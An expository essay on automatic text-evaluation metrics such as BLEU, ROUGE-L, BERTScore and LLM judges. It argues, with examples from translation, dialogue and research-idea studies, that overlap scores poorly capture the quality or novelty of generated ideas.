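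Some of the modest agreement between BLEU and human ratings on Twitter had little to do with content. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, the correlation for two-word BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Length also affected the scores. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average one-word BLEU of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the rest, although humans rated the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

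These dialogue correlations are for single texts, so they aren't directly comparable to the 0.99 in the original BLEU paper, which compared whole systems. Chen and Cherry also found weak correlations for single translated sentences, so part of the contrast between translation and dialogue comes from averaging. Would averaging over a large test set also make the scores for open-ended writing match human judgments more closely?

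*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna et al., 2021) suggests that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of the quality of long answers. The paper uses ELI5, a collection of online forum questions that ask for simple explanations, with answers of a paragraph or more. To find a lower bound for ROUGE-L scores, it tests two methods that don't try to answer the question. One returns a random answer from the training data, and the other copies the question five times. Averaged over the test set, both scored higher than RAG, a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, and came close to BART + DPR, another retrieval system.

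Copying the question five times scores well because the reference answer often repeats the question's names and terms, and because longer outputs tend to get a higher ROUGE-L. A random answer at least matches the style of the forum. Averaging can't remove this kind of error, since the copied question gets undeserved credit on item after item. In another test, Krishna and colleagues copied the training answer to a closely similar question. With the best choice among the retrieved questions, this method reached a ROUGE-L of 28.5, higher than every model they compared. This result is weaker evidence against ROUGE-L, because the answer to a similar question may well be correct.

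In Liu and colleagues' movie example, a good reply is far from the reference, while the copied questions are close to it but answer nothing. The clustering assumption is that good outputs are close to the reference and bad ones are farther away, and in open-ended writing both parts can fail.

### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Translation researchers have meanwhile moved away from relying on BLEU. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of automatic evaluators with human ratings. For whole systems, they measured how often an evaluator and the human raters agreed on which of two systems was better, with an allowance for how certain each was. For single passages, they measured how often the evaluator and the raters agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equally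 good. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Evaluator | What it compares or reads | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings of translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Runs of characters in translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of translation and reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
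| BLEU | Runs of words in translation and reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1, working without a reference, had the best result for whole systems. For single passages, however, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore beat all the language models and the evaluators trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it, but they pointed out that the passages were longer, harder and fewer than in earlier years and covered more languages. The lead is also less impressive given that Sentinel-cand, in the last row, came within about 0.05 of BLEU on single passages. Sentinel-cand uses neither the source nor the reference, so it can't measure whether a translation is accurate.

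A small lead in BLEU is weak evidence of better quality, even when comparing whole systems. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a gap of 3 BLEU points meant an 80 per cent chance that human raters would also find a significant difference.

The quality of the references has also become a problem. In some language pairs, raters ranked the human reference alone at the top. In three others they ranked it much lower, and for English to Chinese it was somewhere between 11th and 13th of 19. BLEU's agreement with the raters about whole systems was 0.15 lower in those three pairs than in the pairs with excellent references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. When several systems translate better than the reference, BLEU counts some of their improvements as errors.

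Cohere's translation team, in *North Small Translate* (2026), took the 2025 findings as evidence that strong language models track human judgment well and older trained metrics no longer do. They scored their own system with GPT-5.6 Sol, without references. The results for whole systems support that decision better than the results for single passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on another family of translation models, also uses an LLM judge as its main measure, with references where they exist. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, note that such judges have become more prominent in recent WMT competitions but can be complex and costly to run. Cost may become less of an obstacle, since the 2026 evaluation findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

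### Would more references solve the problem?

Defenders of reference-based scoring usually argue that one reference is too few. BLEU was designed for several references and counts an n-gram as matched if any of them contains it. Scores designed for a single reference can compare the candidate with each reference separately and combine the results. Tang and colleagues make the argument formally in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023). Ideally, an evaluator would compare a candidate with the whole set of acceptable outputs, which a single reference approximates very poorly. They therefore had a language model paraphrase each reference in many ways. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) describes a similar method that keeps only the most varied of the generated references. This method brought both n-gram and neural scores closer to human judgments.

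Varied wording can also correct a bias in the references. Translators often carry over the word order or vocabulary of the source language, which researchers call translationese. Freitag and colleagues explain in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) that such references favour machine translations with the same habit and penalise more natural ones. They had linguists paraphrase the references as much as possible, because light rewording had barely changed the scores. Scores based on these paraphrases agreed better with human judgments of English-to-German systems, but giving BLEU several references at once did not improve the agreement for high-quality systems.

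One possible reason is that BLEU can match different parts of a sentence to different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that a candidate translation can get credit for both "carry" and "take" when two references use them for the same source word. Each added reference creates more chances for such mixtures.

The earlier example about hallucination shows what paraphrases repair. The first reference was "we use contrastive training to reduce hallucination in summarization". Suppose an evaluator adds a paraphrase, "models trained on matched true and false pairs invent fewer facts when summarizing", and gives each candidate the higher of its two ROUGE-L scores:

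| Candidate | One reference | With the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A, the opposite claim | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B, the same idea in other words | 0 | 0.46 |
| C, a different idea | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Candidate B now gets some credit and overtakes candidate C, which is an improvement if the aim is to recognise the reference's idea. Candidate A still scores highest because it nearly copies the first reference. Candidate C proposes deleting any sentence whose evidence can't be found. That may be the best idea of the three, but adding more paraphrases about contrastive training would raise its score only through accidental matches.

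To give candidate C proper credit, the evaluator would need a reference with the same content. Suppose a research problem has 50 equally good solutions, and a model proposes one of them at random. With references for four different solutions, the model's idea has a match 8 per cent of the time. With four paraphrases of one solution, the figure is 2 per cent. In translation, the corresponding number of solutions is close to one, so a few references cover most of what a good candidate might contain. (Nobody knows the number for a real research problem, and some solutions will be more obvious than others, but it is rarely one.)

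Dialogue researchers have tried using multiple references with different content. Liu and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment by Michel Galley and others in which standard BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgments, even with several reference replies. A modified version, deltaBLEU, which also used human ratings of each reference, had a weak to moderate correlation. Liu and colleagues add that collecting such ratings is often infeasible. It would be even harder for research ideas. A language model could supply dozens of alternative solutions as references, but an expert would have to decide which were good, and the automatic score was supposed to replace that expert judgment.

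## Do the scores agree with researchers about ideas?

Researchers can check an overlap score by judging which of two ideas is better, or which is closer to the reference. Evidence from one check doesn't apply to the other, because a score might be reliable for identifying the reference's idea and still be useless for finding good ideas.

### Which idea is better?

Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023), in *SCIMON*, compared overlap scores with experts' opinions of the ideas. They took the abstracts of 67,408 papers on language technology and separated the sentences about the problem from those about the solution. They gave a model each problem and a seed term, which was a phrase from the real solution, and had it write a one-sentence idea focused on that term. The reference was the original paper's sentence about its solution. For the strictest test, the researchers kept 194 items from 2022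 papers in which the problem and the solution had little in common.

They trained T5, a fairly small language model, on more than 100,000 such items. They gave GPT-4 no special training, only a few examples in its prompt. Six volunteers with graduate training in the field then marked the ideas for 50 of the 194 items as helpful or unhelpful, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Rated helpful |
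|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.151 | 0.624 | 73% |
| GPT-4, with related terms from a network of earlier methods and tasks | 0.152 | 0.626 | 66% |
| T5 | 0.246 | 0.685 | 22% |
| T5, with solutions to similar problems and contrastive training | 0.258 | 0.686 | 48% |

Both scores put T5 well above GPT-4, but the experts preferred GPT-4 by a wide margin. Within the T5 family, the scores and the experts agree on the direction of change. The additions to T5 raised both scores a little and more than doubled the share of helpful ideas. Putting examples in GPT-4's prompt raised its ROUGE-L from 0.130 to 0.151, and people preferred the version with examples in 65 per cent of comparisons, with most of the rest tied. Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar pattern with BLEU, which worked for similar translation systems but not for dissimilar ones. Even within a family, the size of a score's gain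 is a poor guide to how much the ideas improved. T5's BERTScore rose by only 0.001 while its share of helpful ideas rose by 26 percentage points.

### Length and stock phrases

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to GPT-4's ideas being much longer than T5's. In one of their published examples, the problem is to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The reference is a 15-word description of a module that collects sound information and detects the boundaries of speech units. SciMON's initial idea was "A pause prediction model to identify speech unit boundaries". Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "speech unit boundaries", which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.25. Those three words are also the seed term, so the model got credit only for words it had been given.

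After two rounds of revision meant to make it more novel, the idea had grown to 41 words and included attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The longest common subsequence was now four words, "acoustic and unit boundaries", but the F1 had dropped to 0.14 because the idea was so much longer.

T5 also benefited from having learned how abstracts are usually phrased. Many begin with something like "In this paper, we propose a new". The invented ideas "in this paper we propose a new parser for legal contracts" and "in this paper we propose a new dataset for speech recognition" are unrelated, but they share eight of their eleven words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.73.

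Length may have influenced the experts too, which could explain some of GPT-4's lead. For a problem about teaching Irish, GPT-3.5 suggested computer-assisted language learning, and its answer was rated "unhelpful". GPT-4 suggested computer-assisted learning or language-processing tools, added that these could provide interactive, personalised material, and was rated "helpful". GPT-4's answer contains more detail, but the central suggestion is much the same.

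The raters didn't agree especially well. Pairs of raters gave the same label between 44 and 75 per cent of the time, and all the agreement percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each pair had labelled only 16 of the same items. Ratings this noisy can't establish that 73 per cent is better than 66, but the gap between 73 and 22 is too large to be due to chance.

### Helpful ideas and novel ideas

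A helpful idea in this study had to be relevant, clear, scientifically sensible and different enough from the problem statement. Raters had instructions not to expect breakthroughs. One example of a helpful answer in those instructions was just a statement that the seed term was important, with a reason.

Some of the same experts also compared GPT-4's ideas with those in the real papers. In 85 per cent of comparisons, they judged the real idea to be significantly more technical and novel. They also compared the two versions of GPT-4 in the table. They judged the version with related terms more novel in 45 per cent of pairs, and nearly all the rest were ties, although it had received fewer helpful votes. The two versions' overlap scores differ by only 0.001 and 0.002, too little to indicate either result.

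The SciMON results are good evidence that ROUGE-L and BERTScore can misrank different kinds of models on usefulness. They are weaker evidence about novelty, because they include only one comparison on it, between closely related systems.

### Which idea is closer to the reference?

For Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, likeness to the reference is the goal. They study whether models can forecast research. A model reads the titles and abstracts of the papers that most influenced a real AI paper, then tries to write the title and abstract of that paper. (Whether resembling a later paper makes an idea any good is a separate question.)

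To find a suitable score, they took ten held-out papers and had four language models try to predict each one. For each paper, they drew ten texts at random from the models' attempts and the real papers that had influenced it. Five annotators ranked the ten by conceptual similarity to the held-out paper's abstract, with ties allowed. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau between these rankings and several automatic scores, using a version of tau that adjusts for ties. If there are no ties, tau converts directly into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

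| Compared with the human rankings | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, if no ties |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 64% |
| ASPIRE, a measure of similarity between scientific papers | 0.35 | 68% |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 70% |
| LACER, the researchers' own LLM judge | 0.53 | 77% |
| Other human annotators | 0.57 | 79% |

The paper gives the last two values as "0.57 vs. 0.53" without labelling them. The lower value is presumably LACER's, since the paper describes LACER as approaching human agreement.

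ROUGE-L and BERTScore both put more than half the pairs in the right order, which is better than guessing, so they carry some information about likeness. BERTScore does better than ROUGE-L, as one would expect from a score that can match different words with similar meanings. Neither is reliable enough to decide which of two particular ideas is closer to the reference. People would also disagree with each other on about one pair in five.

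The study has some weaknesses. The annotators co-wrote the paper and were also developing LACER, although they tried out variants of it on a separate set of ten papers. The published counts don't match, since four models with three attempts each would produce 12 candidates per paper, but the text gives 30. Ten papers from one field are also a small sample for judging differences as small as the one between ASPIRE and BERTScore.

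### How LACER builds its scale

LACER asks a language model to rate the similarity of two abstracts from 1 to 10. Its prompt shows the model what the scores mean through five series of examples, each based on a real paper. A paraphrase of that paper's abstract represents 10, and a paper that influenced it represents 1. The researchers choose an influencing paper with a moderate amount of n-gram overlap, though other choices made little difference. GPT-5 then writes eight invented abstracts for the scores in between, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task, the technique or the type of contribution.

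In one series, the real paper describes a system that recognises people's clothing and other attributes in footage from Indian city cameras. The example for a score of 1 is the paper on PyTorch, a general software library for machine learning. The example for 4 is an invented benchmark for recognising such attributes in city footage, and the example for 7 is a model adapted to Indian clothing. The judge reads all five series, writes its reasoning about the new pair and gives a score.

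Predictions score higher on this scale when they match a paper's mechanism as well as its subject. Two predictions of a paper on unanswerable questions illustrate this. The paper finds a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question can be answered from the text provided, and uses it as a detector. GPT-4o predicted a framework that sorts questions into answerable, unanswerable and based on a false assumption, which scored 4 because it has the right subject but not the mechanism. A GPT-5 agent with access to earlier literature scored 9 by predicting that answerability would have a roughly linear internal representation, and that adjusting it would change whether the model declines to answer.

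Ajith and colleagues had first tried another LLM-based measure, FacetScore. It extracts four facets from each abstract (purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution), and a model rates the similarity of each facet on a five-point scale. FacetScore is the average of the four ratings. They dropped it because LACER agreed significantly better with the human rankings. The averaging may be part of the problem, since two papers that scored 1 on mechanism and 5 on every other facet would still have a FacetScore of 4, although many researchers would call them different ideas.

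Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that language models' explanations closely resembled human ones, but their verdicts on novelty differed significantly from humans'. LACER's good result on likeness therefore doesn't show that language models are good judges of novelty.

### Floors and ceilings

Ajith and colleagues also scored some texts that no model had written as predictions. One was a random paper from the same broad category as the held-out paper, which shows how high a score can get from the common language of a field. Another was a random choice from the influential papers, and a third was a paraphrase of the held-out paper's own abstract. The table has these three rows and a selection of the models. P stands for precision and R for recall:

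| Text compared with the held-out paper | LACER | ROUGE-L P | ROUGE-L R | BERTScore P | BERTScore R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper, same category | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random influential paper | 4.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained on the task | 3.99 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
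| Paraphrase of the held-out abstract | 10.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 has the same ROUGE-L recall as a random influential paper, and lower precision on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. A program that copied one of its input abstracts at random would therefore match or beat GPT-5 on three of the four overlap scores. Even a random paper from the same category scores at least as high as GPT-5 on both precision measures. Without these comparisons, a reader could easily mistake GPT-5's ROUGE-L recall of 0.16 for partial success.

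LACER ranks the models in nearly the opposite order to ROUGE-L precision. Among the eight language models in the full comparison, 26 of the 28 pairs are in opposite orders on the two measures. Qwen 3 8B, a small model trained on the task, has the highest ROUGE-L precision and the lowest LACER score. Similarly, T5 scored higher than GPT-4 on overlap in the SciMON experiment.

Length probably also explains much of this reversal. Dividing ROUGE-L recall by precision gives the candidate's length relative to the reference. For GPT-5 this ratio is 0.16/0.11, which suggests its abstracts were nearly one and a half times as long as the real ones. Qwen's were about four-fifths as long. On BERTScore, GPT-5 is far behind Qwen in precision but ahead in recall, so a paper reporting only one of the two could support either conclusion.

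The LACER scores in the table come from GPT-5, which may favour its own writing. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5's lead over the random influential paper shrank from 1.36 points to 0.60. The two judges still ranked the texts similarly overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81.

The scale also doesn't work quite as designed. An influential paper is supposed to score 1, but randomly chosen ones average 4.31. One likely reason is that some of the examples are as far apart as PyTorch and street cameras, and most influential papers are closer than that. GPT-5's 5.64 is therefore less impressive than it looks on a 10-point scale, as it is only 1.33 points above the average for papers GPT-5 had already read. The perfect 10.00 for paraphrases is weak evidence too, because the prompt defines a paraphrase as a 10.

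Floors and ceilings make different scores easier to compare. One simple calculation shows how far a score has moved from one to the other:

position = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

GPT-5 scores 9 per cent of the way from the same-category paper (the floor) to the paraphrase (the ceiling) on ROUGE-L recall, 14 per cent on BERTScore recall and 50 per cent on LACER. With the random influential paper as the floor, these figures fall to 0, 6 and 23 per cent. This stricter floor suits idea generation better, because a model that only restates its input has not generated an idea.

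A faithful paraphrase of an abstract, which sets the ceiling, gets a ROUGE-L of only about 0.6, so a much higher score suggests copying. In the earlier example about hallucination, the sentence that reversed the reference's claim scored 0.89. Anyone who reports an overlap score for ideas could compute these rows with very little extra work, as long as they use the same settings throughout. FlowPIE's BERTScores would be much easier to interpret beside the score of an unrelated paper from the same field.

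### Matching ideas against authors' future work

*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* instead uses authors' suggestions for future work as the reference. The researchers collected 100 papers from each of five fields and removed these suggestions. A model then read the rest of each paper and proposed ideas. The Idea Alignment Score measures how well these ideas match the removed suggestions.

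A matching program scores each generated idea from 0 to 1 for how fully it appears in the authors' list. The researchers add up these scores for each paper, divide by the number of ideas, and average the results over all papers in a field. It is unclear which ideas they count, because their formula adds up matches for generated ideas while their text divides by the number of ideas the authors proposed. Suppose the authors proposed two ideas and a model lists four, with matches of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total is 1.8, so the score is 0.9 if divided by the authors' two ideas and 0.45 if divided by the model's four. Dividing by the authors' count lets a model raise its score just by listing more ideas.

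To choose the matching program, the researchers found 61 pairs of matching ideas by hand and added 61 that didn't match. A program that tests whether one sentence logically follows from another classified 65.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for BERTScore with a threshold and 91.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, so they used GPT-3.5.

This directly tests whether BERTScore can recognise the same idea, and 75.4 per cent is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. BERTScore would be less useful in practice, where most pairs don't match. If 10 pairs in 100 matched and its error rate were the same for matching and non-matching pairs, it would find 7 or 8 of the matches but also accept about 22 of the 90 non-matching pairs. Three-quarters of the pairs it accepted would therefore be wrong. Even with GPT-3.5, nearly half of the accepted pairs would be wrong.

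The researchers' BERTScore threshold of 0.68 is also odd, because they describe using the default settings with the large RoBERTa model, whose raw scores are almost never that low. They must have rescaled the scores or changed some other setting, and another team would have to guess which before reusing the threshold.

The second measure in the paper, the Idea Distinctness Index, measures how much a model's ideas for one paper differ from each other, without using a reference. BERT turns each idea into an embedding, and the distinctness of two ideas is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The index is the average over all pairs. If three ideas have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their index is 0.2.

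The test on hand-matched pairs checked the matching program, not this index, so it is no evidence that a higher value means more variety to a human reader. More variety also doesn't mean better ideas. Claude-2 had a higher index than GPT-4, and in computer science and physics its index was also higher than that of the human authors. But when researchers who had written 46 computer science papers rated 460 ideas, they found 77 per cent of Claude-2's relevant, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-4's. They judged 83 per cent of Claude-2's ideas feasible, compared with 97 per cent of GPT-4's. The researchers who ran the study suspect that generating more distinct ideas led Claude-2 to produce more irrelevant and impractical ones.

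The Idea Alignment Score was slightly higher for GPT-4 than for Claude-2 in computer science, which fits the relevance ratings better than the novelty ratings. The authors rated 17 per cent of Claude-2's ideas extremely novel, compared with 7 per cent of GPT-4's, although the shares were almost equal when "very novel" ideas were included. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence about the score in general.

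Three experts examined low-scoring ideas for 15 papers and found two main reasons why these ideas matched the authors' own poorly. Some were too generic, such as a suggestion to try several standard methods for explaining a model's decisions. Others were good ideas that the authors hadn't mentioned. For a paper on contradictions between peer reviewers, one of GPT-4's ideas was to study how those contradictions affect editors' decisions to accept or reject. The researchers considered this a strong, novel problem worth investigating, but it lowered GPT-4's score because it wasn't on the authors' list.

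## Why does a new concept not register in a comparison with a reference?

GPT-4's suggestion about journal editors lost credit because it wasn't on a list that the paper's authors had written. A better matching program wouldn't have helped, since nothing in the comparison showed whether anyone had made the suggestion before. Every overlap score has this limitation, which follows from what goes into it:

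1. Novelty is a relation between an idea and what people knew before it. The same idea can be new in one year and familiar in the next.
2. A program computes an overlap score from the candidate and the reference. Earlier work is not an input.
3. The same pair of texts therefore gets the same score, whatever people knew before.
4. A number that stays the same when an idea stops being new cannot be a measure of novelty.

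Let S(c, r) be the score of candidate c against reference r, and N(c, K) the novelty of c given a body of earlier work K. Suppose the idea in c is absent from K₁ but present in K₂, so that N(c, K₁) and N(c, K₂) differ. S(c, r) is the same in both cases because it does not depend on K, so N cannot be computed from it alone.

BERTScore doesn't detect new concepts either, even though its encoder was trained on a huge amount of earlier text. It uses the encoder only to compute cosine similarities between words, and never checks whether the candidate's claim occurs in that text. The optional idf weights don't help, since they are computed only from the references.

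### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago's library school proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers spasm. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson combined facts from two sets of medical articles. One set showed that Raynaud's patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together, and the other showed that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both. A later letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989), described the hypothesis as "not previously proposed" and pointed to a clinical trial that supported it.

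The trial's full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), covers 32 patients who took capsules of fish oil or an olive oil placebo. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Fish oil helped only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease.

If the reference is "dietary fish oil may benefit patients with Raynaud's syndrome" and the candidate is "fish oil could help patients with Raynaud's syndrome", six words match in the same order and the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.71. The candidate would have been a new hypothesis in 1985, a repeat of a published one in 1987, and a rough summary of a trial result in 1990, but its score against this reference would have been 0.71 in all three years.

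Researchers who use Swanson's discovery as a test case have to bring in the date themselves. In *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, they gave their program only sentences from before 1986, because they regarded the hypothesis as public knowledge from then on. The cut-off decides whether a program has rediscovered the link or merely repeated it. Comparing its output with Swanson's sentence wouldn't reveal which. (Measures that compare an idea with earlier papers do take this information as an input, though they have problems of their own.)

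### When the reference is itself new

A defender of overlap scores could accept all this and still argue that resembling the held-out paper is a sign of novelty, because the paper was new when it came out. This is right in the extreme case where a candidate makes exactly the paper's claim and that claim was new at the time.

A similarity score can correlate with novelty and still miss most new ideas. Suppose a model writes 100 ideas about a problem. Five match the held-out paper's idea, 25 are different but equally new, and 70 repeat earlier work. A perfect similarity score would give 1 to the five matches and 0 to everything else. Its correlation with novelty would be 0.35, since every idea it rewards is new, but it would give the other 25 new ideas the same 0 as the 70 old ones.

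If the model instead produced ten ideas that matched the paper and 20 other new ones, the correlation would rise to 0.51. The model would still have produced 30 new ideas, but they would be less varied. The correlation depends on how often the model's new ideas happen to match the paper's.

Overlap scores are a far from perfect test of whether a candidate contains the reference's idea, partly because most of a new paper's abstract covers the field, the problem and standard methods, which aren't new. Suppose 20 words of a 200-word abstract express the new claim, and those words occur nowhere else in it. A candidate that reproduced everything except the claim would have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.90, while one with only the claim would have 0.10. In the study by Ajith and colleagues, earlier papers did as well as GPT-5's predictions on ROUGE-L recall. So a score may have no correlation with novelty,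 or a negative one, even when every reference is new.

### One hypothesis, five candidates

Swanson's hypothesis shows several ways in which sharing words and sharing an idea come apart. The reference is again "dietary fish oil may benefit patients with Raynaud's syndrome", and "Raynaud's" counts as one word:

| Candidate | Relation to the reference | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
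| dietary olive oil may benefit patients with Raynaud's syndrome | Same claim about the trial's placebo | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| fish oil could help patients with Raynaud's syndrome | Same hypothesis, reworded | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| dietary fish oil reduces blood viscosity and patients with Raynaud's syndrome have high blood viscosity | Known facts, no conclusion | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| magnesium may benefit patients with migraine | Different hypothesis | 0.44 | 0.53 |
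| magnesium deficiency might contribute to migraine | Different hypothesis, other wording | 0 | 0 |

The olive oil sentence scores highest because it changes only one word. In the earlier example about hallucination, changing one word reversed the claim. Here the change produces a different claim of the same form, which a test for contradictions might not catch.

The sentence about blood viscosity contains nothing that was new in 1986, yet it has higher recall than the reworded hypothesis. The only reference words it lacks are "may benefit", which express the new link. Shahhosseini and colleagues use Boden's term combinatorial creativity for new recombinations of existing concepts. Boden distinguishes this from exploratory creativity, a structured search within a set of concepts, and from transformational creativity, which changes the set itself. A combinatorial idea can consist entirely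 of familiar words, so its vocabulary doesn't show that it is new.

Another of Swanson's classic hypotheses links migraine and magnesium. Its score against the fish oil reference depends on how it is worded, not on how new it was. One wording scores 0.53, entirely because it shares the stock phrase "may benefit patients with", and another scores 0.

Matching single words also ignores which thing acts on which. "The generator trains the verifier" and "the verifier trains the generator" describe different methods, but their ROUGE-1 is 1 and their ROUGE-2 is still 0.75.

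### Controlled tests of BERTScore

Since BERTScore compares words in context, one might expect it to handle such cases better. Researchers can check this by scoring texts that contain known errors. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, took German sentences that each had a faulty machine translation and two correct English ones. One of the correct versions was an independent human translation, and the other was the machine's output after a person had corrected it. The researchers used one correct version as the reference and checked whether BERTScore gave the other a higher score than the faulty translation. The table shows how often it did:

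| Error in the faulty translation | Independent translation as reference | Corrected machine output as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Untranslated word | 100.0% | 72.7% |

When the reference was the corrected machine output, the faulty translation shared most of its wording, and BERTScore did slightly worse than chance on every type of error in the table except untranslated words. BLEU did worse still. It was right less than 50 per cent of the time in every category with an independent reference, and less than 13 per cent with the corrected output. Generated ideas seldom follow a hidden abstract that closely, so the right-hand column is close to a worst case. But it does show that BERTScore tends to prefer a near-copy with a mistake to a correct text in different words.

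BERTScore also tends to be higher when two texts share a style. In another experiment, Hanna and Bojar compared partly corrected sentences from essays by non-native speakers with another annotator's full corrections. Sentences with five remaining errors averaged 0.812, while the pairs of correct translations in the first experiment averaged only 0.587, apparently because two people had phrased them independently.

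He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, report results that look more favourable. They damaged human-written texts in many ways, such as negating sentences or swapping nouns, verbs or names, and BERTScore passed most of the tests. However, a metric passes if its average score keeps falling as the damage increases, however small the fall. BLEU passed all the translation tests by this standard. The results show that BERTScore's average score falls when nouns are swapped, but it may still penalise the swaps far too little.

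BERTScore failed to penalize news summaries when He et al. cut off their ends. Precision rose enough to cancel out the loss of recall, so F1 didn't fall. He et al. suspect that different summaries of an article agree most in their opening parts. If so, the cut removed the less predictable material and left the part that any summary would contain. A description of a research idea that starts conventionally and ends with something new could likewise gain precision if the new part were cut.

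They also had a program search for individual changes that BERTScore wouldn't penalise. In one sentence, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28 per cent. But the program had selected such cases, and when the researchers applied similar changes to a whole dataset, the changes did not consistently escape a penalty.

Changes that reverse a claim are a more systematic problem. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), test sentences with a single error that flipped the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

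### Can training repair the scores?

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tried to repair this weakness in BLEURT, which uses a BERT model trained to predict human ratings. They built a collection of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased, combined it with rated translations, and trained a small version of BLEURT on most of the result. They called the new metric NegBLEURT. The table shows how far the scores fell when someone changed a translation in various ways, with the older BLEURT-20 for comparison:

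| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Negated | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| All letters made lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 |

BLEURT-20 lowered the score about as much for an antonym as for missing capital letters. BLEURT-20 and NegBLEURT use different scales, so the drops below are percentages of each metric's drop for an unrelated translation. For negation, the drop was 19 per cent under BLEURT-20 and 57 per cent under NegBLEURT. For antonyms, it rose from 11 to 23 per cent. For a changed number it stayed at about 6 per cent, and for shuffled words it fell from 57 to 3 per cent. NegBLEURT is based on a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, so some of these differences may not come from the new training.

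Still, the improvement is largest for the kind of change that the training pairs contained. A metric can learn that "not" matters because "not" reverses claims of all kinds, but new research ideas don't depend on any fixed set of words. The decisive word in Swanson's hypothesis was "fish", which should get no special weight in most sentences.

### What ideas share besides words

To recognise an idea, a score would have to compare what two texts say about things, as well as which things they mention. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) draws this distinction for analogies in *Structure-Mapping*, arguing that the strength of an analogy doesn't depend on how many features two things share. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

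Gentner separates attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. LARGE(x) is an attribute and COLLIDE(x, y) is a relation. There are also higher-order relations, which connect other relations, as when one event causes another. In this notation, the part of Swanson's reasoning that concerns viscosity might look like this:

- LOWERS(fish oil, blood viscosity)
- HIGH-IN(blood viscosity, Raynaud's patients)
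- HELPS(fish oil, Raynaud's patients)

The facts about viscosity were already in the literature. The new relation was HELPS, which connects things doctors already knew. Rewording the hypothesis leaves the relations unchanged, but replacing fish oil with olive oil in the conclusion breaks its connection to the known facts, even though nearly all the words stay the same.

Attributes and relations can match independently of each other, which gives four kinds of comparison:

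| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Texts that share attributes often share words, so an overlap score is likely to be high for both literal similarity and mere appearance, and low for both analogies and anomalies. The score can therefore fail to distinguish a superficial match from a real one, or a deep match from no match.

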